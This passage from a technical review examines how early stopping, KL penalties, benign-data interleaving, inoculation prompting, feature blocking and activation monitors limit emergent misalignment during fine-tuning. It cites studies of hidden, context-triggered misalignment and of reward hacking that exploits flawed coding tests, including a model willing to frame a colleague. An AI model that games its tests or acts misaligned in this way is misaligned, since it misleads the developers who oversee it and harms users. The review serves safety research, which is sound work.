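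Ordinary prompts can also reveal misalignment if they resemble the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. They did not test early stopping, but a model stopped early could plausibly have the same weakness, so its tests should include off-task questions in the format of the training data.

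Models that reason before answering also need testing with reasoning off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice of which 75% was harmful, and compared it with a control trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the model's share of aligned answers about self-interest was 1.2 percentage points lower than the control's, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. This result would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. With reasoning off, the same model's share was 30.4 points lower.

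### Fine-tuning services without checkpoints

Schreiber and Goldstein had no GPT-4o checkpoints to choose from, so they reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction.

In a kernel model trained with small steps, this would have the same effect as stopping 3% of the way through the run. In a real network, the smaller steps may also help by changing the features less. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, but a customer of such a service benefits either way.

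The result is promising but comes from a single setting, and the size of the reduction depends on the starting gap. Elsewhere the paper reports the GPT-4o gap on its alignment benchmark as 13.4 percentage points, or 1.34 points out of 10. From there, a remaining gap of 0.56 would be a reduction of only 58%. That remaining gap would also be more than four standard errors from zero in the power example above, so this model would probably fail the test for a safe checkpoint.

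Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that trying several learning rates could remove 85% to 95% of the misalignment, but they are extrapolating from open models. Each rate requires a full training run, and the chosen rate, like a chosen checkpoint, needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Warning signals in the weights and activations

Testing hundreds of prompts at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so several researchers have looked for a signal inside the model that takes less to measure. One candidate is movement of the weights along a direction already associated with misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Fierro and Roger could detect emergent misalignment during training from the cosine similarity between the weight updates and such a direction, but only in models with about 7 billion weights.

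Other evidence suggests that the choice of direction matters a lot. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the direction in which a small change to the original weights would most increase a measure of misalignment. The total weight changes of three misaligned models had cosine similarities of about 0.003 to 0.004 with this direction. That is hundreds of times more than chance would produce among 10 billion weights, but the weight change from a single training step on harmless chat had a higher similarity. The comparison is imperfect because a long run can curve away from its initial direction. Still, a developer who relied on this signal could flag a harmless run and miss a harmful one.

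The size of the weight change is a poor predictor of misalignment. When Nghiem and colleagues tested it, it missed 50% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones.

Their own monitor uses the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. For each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, they run the original model on prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, then find the direction that separates the two sets of activations. At each checkpoint, they measure how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along each direction. A separate model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, predicts the misalignment rate from these movements. On three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

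However, it rarely gives advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the measured misalignment rate crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It is best used to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, though it may also catch changes that such a test misses. When Kaplan applied the published code to Qwen3.5-9B, the internal readings rose steadily with the share of harmful training data, even where the model's answers with reasoning on looked normal.

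The monitor also transfers poorly to some new settings. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger Qwen model and about 22% of those in runs that updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. Recalibrating it for the larger model cut the misses to 16%, but this required fine-tuning runs with known misalignment rates, including some that produced misaligned models. A developer would therefore have to deliberately misalign a model before the monitor could help choose a stopping point for the real run.

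## How early stopping compares with penalties and added data

Besides stopping training early, a developer can limit off-task change by adding a penalty to the loss, changing the training data or prompts, or suppressing chosen features inside the model. These methods restrain different things, and early stopping helps some of them but may undermine others.

Early stopping limits whatever the model learns slowly, whether useful or harmful, much as a penalty on distance from the starting model would. It doesn't require knowing what the harm looks like.

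A KL penalty limits how far a fine-tuned model's outputs move from the original model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The developer adds to the training loss λ times the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on a chosen set of prompts. If the original model gives one of two answers 5% of the time and the fine-tuned model gives it 95% of the time, the divergence is 2.65. Outputs on other prompts can still change, except where those prompts share features with the chosen ones.

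Benign examples mixed into the training data raise the loss of any model that misbehaves on them, so a broadly bad character no longer fits the whole dataset. Feature blocking penalizes changes in selected internal features but not in the rest of the model.

KL penalties, benign data and feature blocking start to constrain training only after the model has begun to change. At the first step the model is still the original, so a KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The same is true of a penalty on changed features. Benign examples also produce almost no gradient if the model already answers them well.

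### When stopping early makes matters worse

A model with two weights illustrates the effect this delay can have. Half of its training examples are harmful and half are benign. Every example has a character feature of size 1, and the harmful ones also have a topic feature of size 1. The target output is 1 on harmful examples and 0 on benign ones. The weights, u for character and v for topic, both start at zero. The output is u + v on the task and u on an off-task prompt.

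If the loss is half the sum of the two squared errors, gradient flow gives

du/dt = (1 − u − v) − u

dv/dt = 1 − u − v

The harmful examples push both weights up in proportion to the remaining task error, 1 − u − v. The benign examples push u back down in proportion to u, which is nothing at the start. The off-task change therefore rises until the two forces balance, then falls:

u(t) = 0.447 × (exp(−0.382t) − exp(−2.618t))

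The last column of the table is for an off-task prompt that mentions the topic in passing, so the prompt's topic feature is half size.

| Time t | Task fit | Off-task change | Off-task change, topic mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.424 | 0.195 | 0.309 |
| 0.86 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.912 | 0.142 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.010 | 0.502 |

Stopping at t = 0.86 would give the largest off-task change of the run, with only 72.5% of the task learned. Training until t = 10 improves both.

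The benign data help from the beginning, because with harmful examples alone the off-task change would be half the task fit throughout. But most of the help comes late, because the narrow solution is further from the starting point than the broad one. Fitting the harmful examples with both weights at 0.5 moves the weights a distance of 0.71, while fitting them with the topic weight alone moves them a distance of 1. Staying near the start therefore favours the broad solution. An explicit distance penalty has the same flaw, and at its worst setting in this example it leaves an off-task change of 0.2.

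With a limit of 0.1 on the off-task change in this example, a developer who tested checkpoints in order and stopped at the first failure would end up near t = 0.12, with 21% of the task learned. They would never test the good checkpoints at the end of the run. When the data include benign examples, it therefore makes sense to test checkpoints from the whole run before choosing one.

### What each method costs

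*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for one epoch on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good method has to prevent broad misalignment, still let the model learn the narrow bad behaviour, and not interfere with harmless tasks.

The KL penalty was computed on the training prompts. Two other methods were also tested, both of which push the model towards bad behaviour during training so that the weights change less in that direction. Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting instead uses a system prompt that tells the model it is an evil, malicious assistant. The developer removes this prompt after training.

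Interleaving added benign instructions and answers amounting to 5% of the training set. A refined version selected the examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than an aligned one, then removed refusals. The misaligned models came from domains other than the one under test.

The first two columns below show averages across the four harmful datasets. The algebra task swaps the meanings of plus and times, and the Faroese task asks questions about short texts. In the last column, a smaller model learns school mathematics by reinforcement learning, producing its own answers and receiving rewards for good ones.

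| Method | Broad misalignment | Trained bad behaviour | Swapped algebra | Faroese questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
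| Interleaving, refined | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% | Not tested |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but large drops in task performance are less likely to be noise. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all, presumably because the original model gave the correct answers very low probability. It did no such damage on the Faroese questions, so the effect depends on how far a task departs from what the model already does.

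Persona-vector steering left the mathematics model well below the 66.3% it scored with no fine-tuning, probably because a model steered towards evil while generating its own answers produces few good ones to learn from. Kaczér and colleagues also tested a penalty on the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activity, but it had almost no effect on misalignment.

Their trials of different KL penalty strengths resemble the results on early stopping. Broad misalignment was much easier to reduce without weakening the trained behaviour for insecure code than for medical advice. On insecure code, λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely reduced the trained behaviour, from 51.6% to 50.2%. On medical advice, the same strength only about halved broad misalignment, from 19.8% to 10.3%. Raising λ to 0.1 brought it down to 1.6%, but the trained behaviour fell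 from 51.7% to 35.8%.

That is roughly what one would expect from a penalty on the training prompts. In the two-weight model without benign data, such a penalty shrinks u and v by the same factor, so the task and off-task changes shrink together. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts would act more like benign data, because it would pull u back towards zero. The penalty may also need to stay in place during later training. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues trained models under a KL penalty and found that misalignment spread again after a little further training without it.

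Inoculation prompting worked much better in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. It cut broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 35.4% to 5.8%, but the trained behaviour also fell from 64.3% to 44.6%. Refined interleaving at 5% left 7.9% of answers misaligned on the same dataset and kept the trained behaviour at 59.2%.

Interleaving worked far better than the two-weight model predicts. When benign examples have 5% of the harmful examples' weight, the off-task change in that model peaks at 0.47 and takes until about t = 93 to fall to 0.05. In the experiments, 5% was enough within one epoch. Real benign examples may share many more features with the test questions than the two-weight model allows. The model therefore shows that off-task change can rise before benign data reduces it, but it is a poor guide to how much benign data a developer needs.

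### Why results on interleaving disagree

Other researchers have found interleaving less effective. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates this disagreement using the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 and finds that no single property of the benign data explains it. Much of the disagreement comes from the test itself. The standard questions are short, and longer ones give substantially different measurements of misalignment, so two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

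The study also identifies a region of the model's internal activity that predicts whether a given set of benign examples will work. Rewriting benign data to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. This fits the idea that benign examples have to share features with the harmful ones, since an example that lacks the character feature can't bring that feature's weight back down.

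In the two-weight model, the off-task change falls to almost zero on a plain prompt but stays near 0.5 on a prompt that mentions the topic. This is because the model has learned from the benign data to associate the harmful behaviour with the topic.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on bad security, legal and medical advice with 20% benign data added, which left 1.9% to 5.6% of answers to ordinary questions misaligned. They then put one sentence about the user's situation before each question, such as that the user was changing some passwords. Misalignment rose to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical advice. Similar sentences about everyday matters had much less effect (1.1%, 1.7% and 11.7%), so prompt length can't explain most of the rise.

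To break the link between topic and harm, they add opening sentences from random training prompts to copies of benign examples, leaving the answers unchanged. For example, a question about a film character's Instagram account might follow a complaint about security alerts. When these copies replaced half the benign data, misalignment on the cued questions fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%, and the model still gave bad advice on at least 92.9% of requests in its training domain.

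Copies without an added sentence did not help. Copies with sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit, so much of the gain comes from showing the model good answers after any description of a situation. Most of the remaining misaligned answers ignored the question and gave bad advice on the situation the user had mentioned, so some of them may count as the trained behaviour.

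Dubiński and colleagues had already found hidden misalignment of this kind in larger models. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Fine-tuning on 10,000 benign chat examples after the harmful data didn't solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code could then pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

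### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting also ties bad behaviour to a context, the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that restoring the prompt brings the misalignment back, and that harmless prompts of a similar form can do the same, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model trained on its own outputs or on answers that included reasoning.

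The meaning of the prompt may not matter much during training. The post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that strange system prompts also narrow the misalignment. The resulting models behave badly on the training topic, with or without the prompt, and on any topic when the prompt is present. This suggests that inoculation works at least partly by giving the model something distinctive to associate with the behaviour. In the two-weight model, that would amount to adding a large feature that ordinary prompts lack. Adding it lowers the ratio of off-task change to task fit at every point in training, whereas early stopping can't change that ratio.

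*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a training stage before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, a model inoculated this way was misaligned on 17% of prompts outside the training domain, compared with 41% for a model without the intervention. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well outside the domain. The earlier inoculation also reduced misalignment inside the domain, from 49% to 21%, which is useful if the bad advice was in the data by accident but a drawback if the developer wanted the narrow behaviour.

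### Blocking chosen features

*BLOCK-EM* tests a more targeted penalty on Llama-3.1-8B. It looks for internal features that control misalignment, much as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. It keeps 20 features that can both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a model misaligned by training on bad financial advice.

During the new fine-tuning run, the penalty applies only when one of these features moves in the harmful direction. If a harmful feature has activity 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 in the model under training, the penalty is the square of the difference, 0.09. If its activity falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies only when activity falls below its level in the original model.

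In one-epoch runs, blocking cut misalignment by up to 95%. At one strong setting, blocking the features found in the financial model reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect. Across a range of strengths, blocking gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or steering. The comparison did not include interleaved data, which gave the best overall results in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments.

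The protection weakened in longer runs, as the model learned to produce the behaviour in other ways. At a moderate setting, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, not far below the roughly 40% after one epoch without blocking. This happened even though the penalty on the 20 blocked features stayed close to zero throughout. Expanding the blocked set to 100 features by adding some from the relapsed model lowered misalignment at every stage of the longer runs.

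This is a good reason to combine blocking with early stopping. Early stopping does little to prevent a change that the model learns quickly, but blocking removes what seems to be the quickest route to that change, and a short run can largely avoid the slower routes that remain.

### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The runs of different lengths in *BLOCK-EM* come closest to a test of early stopping combined with another method. They show less misalignment when training ends sooner, but they don't compare a stopping point chosen by checkpoint tests with a fixed number of epochs. *BLOCK-EM* also combines blocking with freezing all the layers after the blocked one. With this combination, misalignment in the financial runs fell from 38% to 3% with almost no rise in incoherence, but freezing did not prevent the relapse in longer runs.

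*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) combines inoculation prompting with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. The combination is meant to stop the inoculation prompt from reviving the misalignment. The experiments cover three models and four harmful datasets, and test each model with and without the training prompt.

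Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping early after applying a feature-level method or monitoring the weights, but they leave such combinations to future work. Customers of a fine-tuning service that doesn't provide checkpoints can still use inoculation prompts and benign examples, which only require changing the training file.

The most important gap in the evidence is how early stopping works when combined with interleaved data. Mai and Kaczér kept the last checkpoint of every run, so their results can't show whether misalignment rose and then fell during training. If it did, a developer who added benign data and stopped early could end up with a more misaligned model than one who only added the data. A test would need a run on interleaved data with closely spaced checkpoints, each scored on the task, on plain off-task questions and on questions that mention the training topic.

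## Where the explanation weakens in large models and long runs

The mathematics of early stopping describes a model that trains once, in small steps, on a fixed set of examples. But developers train large language models in several stages, often with large steps, and partly on text the models generate themselves. Each of these differences weakens at least one of the four premises: that early stopping acts like a penalty on distance from the starting weights, that fine-tuning resembles training a kernel model, that the model learns the task before the unwanted behaviour, and that developers can find the stopping point.

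### Larger models and narrower windows

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to become more misaligned. Across their 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between the number of weights and the alignment gap after training on insecure code was 0.67. For the open models trained on bad medical advice, it was 0.90.

The correlation for code depends heavily on a few large models. The four with 200 billion weights or more had average gaps between 1.1 and 3.7 points. Among the nine smaller models, the published gaps give a correlation of about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. GPT-4o's rank also depends on an outside estimate of its size. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o might account for the whole correlation, or that it might reflect differences between model families. They suggest there may be a threshold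 near 200 billion weights instead of a steady increase.

Other results are hard to reconcile with such a threshold. Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with 14 to 32 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues did so in two 32-billion-weight models. Training on Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical data misaligned every model they tried, the smallest of which had 4 billion weights. If a threshold exists, it probably applies only to insecure code and similarly weak training data. The data's format matters too, since Li and colleagues cut misalignment by about half just by changing it.

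Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues found that 4.0% of answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model were misaligned after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein measured gaps in average score of 0.22 and 0.18 points in a Llama model of the same size, neither significant, and classed the model as unaffected. If 4% of responses lose 5 points each, the average falls by 0.2 points, so the two groups may have measured a similar effect.

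For early stopping, the more serious problem is how quickly the largest models can change. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of about 40, and it failed the test at the next one. The interval between learning the task and becoming misaligned could therefore be only a few updates long. A developer who tested every ten steps could easily miss it, even though the model learned the task first. This undermines the fourth premise but not the third.

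Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would stretch an interval of four steps to about 40, which would allow many more checkpoints but make the run ten times as long.

Model size alone doesn't determine the width of the interval. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1 but has had no post-training, and it stayed safe until step 36 in its one affected run.

### What real training does to the kernel

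The width theorems imply that larger networks should follow their linear approximations more closely, which would make the off-task change easier to predict but not necessarily smaller. However, the theorems cover plain gradient descent with very small steps. Most fine-tuning of large models uses Adam and LoRA, and that combination can change the kernel quickly.

LoRA adds a constant multiple of the product BA to a weight matrix. B usually starts at zero and A with small random numbers. If x is a prompt's input to that layer, the starting kernel depends on x only through Ax. The kernel therefore stays fixed only while A hardly changes and B stays small.

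Under plain gradient descent, A hardly changes at first, because its gradient is proportional to B. Adam removes most of this effect, because it moves weights with tiny gradients about as far per step as weights with large ones. Suppose the entries of A are typically about 0.01 in size and the learning rate is 0.0001. An entry that moves in the same direction for 40 steps changes by about 0.004, or 40% of its size. After a change this large, the kernel at the start of training could poorly approximate the kernel at the end.

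High learning rates add to the problem. Rofin and colleagues found that they change a model's features more than lower ones do, even at the same training loss. Early stopping can still work without the kernel premise, but a developer can't use the eigenvalues at the start of training to predict which behaviour will change first, or when.

### Why longer pre-training makes fine-tuning more disruptive

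Overtraining can also happen before fine-tuning begins. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where longer pre-training improves the original model but worsens the fine-tuned one.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports the results of fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on science questions. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as many tokens.

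Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its pre-training data one at a time, strongest first. The network represents each feature's strength as a product of two weights. If both weights are still close to zero when fine-tuning begins, neither has an appreciable gradient, so fine-tuning barely changes that feature. It shifts the strength of every feature the network has already learned towards what the new task requires.

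Suppose the pre-training data have four features with strengths 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the fine-tuning task requires strengths of 4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. The pre-training loss is the sum of the squared errors in the four strengths. The last column shows the effect of stopping fine-tuning when each learned feature has moved halfway to its required strength.

| Features learned in pre-training | Pre-training loss before fine-tuning | Loss after full fine-tuning | Loss after stopping halfway |
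|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.50 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 5.25 | 1.31 |

Learning the third feature lowers the original model's loss by 1, but full fine-tuning then disturbs that feature, which adds 2.25 to the loss. Fully fine-tuned models therefore do best if pre-training ends after two features. Stopping fine-tuning halfway cuts the damage to a quarter, so longer pre-training no longer hurts, but the model has only half learned the new strengths. Springer and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for an explicit penalty on distance from the pretrained model. A stronger penalty delays the point at which more pre-training becomes harmful but leaves a higher fine-tuning loss.

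This exposes a gap in the first premise. Early stopping limits how far a model moves, but the harm also depends on how sensitive the model is to movement. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express this with an approximation for small weight changes near the end of pre-training:

increase in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

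If longer pre-training makes the curvature four times as large, fine-tuning needs to move the weights only half as far to do the same damage. A stopping point that worked for an earlier version of a model may therefore be too late for a version with more pre-training.

Rofin and colleagues trace the extra curvature to the learning rate in pre-training. If the learning rate η times the curvature in some direction exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle anywhere with sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) much above 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which raises that limit. Cutting η to a tenth allows sharpness ten times as large.

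To test this in large models, Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In two models with 3 and 8 billion weights, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell. In the smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. They do not claim that the lower rate caused the rise in sensitivity, because they compared existing checkpoints and did not train new models with different schedules. The theory of this limit also comes mainly from work on plain gradient descent, whereas developers mostly train language models with adaptive optimizers.

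Lowering the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' experiments on models with 15 to 90 million weights, every run ended with the learning rate at zero, yet models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. Longer runs also have more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of training on more tokens is hard to separate from the effect of those steps.

Watts and colleagues provide better evidence that sharpness matters, because they changed it deliberately. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours flatter regions. They pretrained models of 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, with and without this method, and fine-tuned them on code to the same loss. Fine-tuning raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 in the ordinary models and 0.1 in the flatter ones. In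 a billion-weight OLMo model, using the method only for a final 50 billion tokens of training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

These studies measure lost ability rather than misalignment, mostly in small models. Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may tolerate more pre-training, although they may just reach the harmful point later. The nearest evidence on alignment comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap between insecure-code and secure-code training, which suggests a general sensitivity to fine-tuning rather than a specific vulnerability to harmful data.

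### Damage within the first epoch

Some models lose much of their safety training so quickly that training for fewer epochs gives no protection. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, then measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests.

After one epoch on the English data, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with the requests rose from 30.2% to 65.5%. That epoch contained slightly fewer examples than DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen by its safe checkpoint at step 8. Training for three epochs seldom changed the English results much. After five epochs, compliance often fell to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to a collapse in the models' general abilities.

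Reducing the strength of the updates helped more than reducing the number of epochs. When Hawkins and colleagues cut the constant that multiplies the LoRA correction to a quarter, Gemma-3-1B's compliance after one epoch was 44.1%. The difference was larger with translated training data, where compliance was 36.8% instead of 72.0% for Portuguese and 44.8% instead of 76.8% for Hindi. Weaker updates resemble stopping partway through the epoch, but the experiment tested no checkpoints there, so it doesn't show whether stopping would have worked as well.

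The effect varies widely between models. English training raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance only from 34.5% to 38.4% and barely changed Gemma-3-4B's. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, probably in part because the model became worse at answering anything.

Hawkins and colleagues did not measure how quickly the models learned the training task, so their results are only indirect evidence about the third premise. The results do show that a model can change substantially in less than one pass through a small dataset.

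A further result, from Hawkins and colleagues, complicates the link between distance and behaviour. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the internal direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In five of the six models, the English data moved it furthest, yet these versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate. In both Llama models, the versions that had moved least showed the largest increases in compliance. Each comparison covers only nine languages and measures movement in the model's activity, not its weights. Even so, the result suggests that a small change inside a model should not be taken as evidence of a small change in its behaviour.

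### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which change after each update, so it has no fixed set of examples to fit. The share fitted by time t is therefore no longer 1 − exp(−λt), and the second premise fails even if the network's kernel never changes.

The timing can also be quite different. Suppose a model can either solve a coding problem honestly or exploit a flaw in the tests (reward hacking), which earns one more unit of reward. If p is the probability of hacking, the simplest form of reinforcement learning raises the log-odds of hacking at the rate p(1 − p), since the model can learn only from behaviour it already tries.

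| Change in the probability of the hack | Training time required |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 |

For 88% of this run, the model hacks less than 1% of the time, and then the rate rises quickly. By contrast, fine-tuning on written examples of the hack would raise the log-odds at the rate 1 − p, which is highest at the start. The change from 0.1% to 90% would take about 18 units of time. Practical algorithms rescale the rewards, so their timing will differ. Even so, a long series of clean checkpoints is weaker evidence of safety when the model generates its own training data.

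Early stopping can still have a mathematical justification in reinforcement learning, though a different one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the reward used in training (the proxy) differs from the one the developer wants (the true reward). The paper describes a model's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each possible behaviour is then a point in a many-sided shape, and each reward function is a direction in the same space.

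Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the shape, then along that face. Suppose the face runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's. The proxy then rises at a rate proportional to cos φ, while in the worst case the true reward changes at a rate proportional to cos(φ + θ). The true reward can therefore fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, this threshold is half the maximum. On a face at 70 degrees, the proxy still rises at 34% of its maximum rate, but the true reward could be falling.

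Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. Average losses of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment.

Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The developer would need a reliable upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. θ may also be large, since a scoring system that gives full marks to a hack may be a very poor guide to the true reward. As θ approaches 90 degrees, sin θ approaches 1 and the rule allows almost no training. The guarantee also covers only the true reward for the task, whereas emergent misalignment concerns prompts that are not used in training.

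In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to hack in the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with four open models ranging from 7 to 120 billion weights.

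The models trained on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. In one set of runs, the instructions described the flaws but told the model not to exploit them. Every model learned to exploit the flaws under most of the settings tested, including some with a KL penalty. The resulting misalignment was much less consistent. The highest overall misalignment rate listed for these runs was 6.4%, in Olmo-32B.

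In a second set of runs, the models learned about the flaws from about 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning began. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. One Olmo-7B run had a misalignment rate of 12.8% overall and 65% on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. But Olmo-7B also became slightly more misaligned when Golechha and colleagues repeated the training without the flaws, so hacking probably doesn't explain all of the change.

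A developer might respond by stopping as soon as hacking appears. This would be cautious, but it would end many runs in which little broad misalignment would have followed. It is also unclear whether this would be soon enough, because Golechha and colleagues report misalignment throughout training for only one run, and for the others they chose a checkpoint just after hacking had peaked. Fixing the flawed tests is probably better than trying to stop just before the model learns to exploit them.

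### Short stages that add up

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, for example on new documents, then on dialogues, then with reinforcement learning. Stopping early in each stage limits how far the model moves from that stage's starting point, but not how far it ends up from the original model.

If ten stages each move the weights by a distance of 1 in the same direction, the total distance is 10. By Watts and colleagues' approximation, the damage is then 100 times that of a single stage. If each stage instead moves at right angles to all the others, the total distance is only about 3.2, and the damage is ten times that of a single stage at the same curvature. Stages also add up in the least-squares example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. Ten stages on the same data, each stopped at t = 3, are equivalent to one run to t = 30. The model learns 26% of the slow pattern in the first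 stage and 95% by the end of the tenth.

Tests can miss this accumulation if they compare each model only with the one before it. Suppose five stages each lower the average alignment score by 0.2 points. By the earlier power calculation, a test with 720 responses would detect a gap of that size only about a third of the time, so most stages would probably pass. Comparing the final model with the original would almost certainly detect the total drop of one point.

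Direct evidence on accumulation is scarce, but Golechha and colleagues report one relevant case. They tested their models after training on the synthetic documents and before any reinforcement learning. Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B had already become significantly more misaligned, while the smaller model in each family had not. The researchers note that Anthropic reported no such increase at this stage. A developer who tested only the final model could blame reinforcement learning for misalignment that an earlier stage had caused, and stopping reinforcement learning sooner would not remove that misalignment.

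Successive training stages may also make a model more fragile. If lowering the learning rate at the end of pre-training increases sharpness, doing so at the end of each fine-tuning stage could have a similar effect, and the next stage would then do more damage for the same distance moved in weight space. Rofin and colleagues studied this effect only in pre-training, so how much it matters over several rounds of fine-tuning is unknown.
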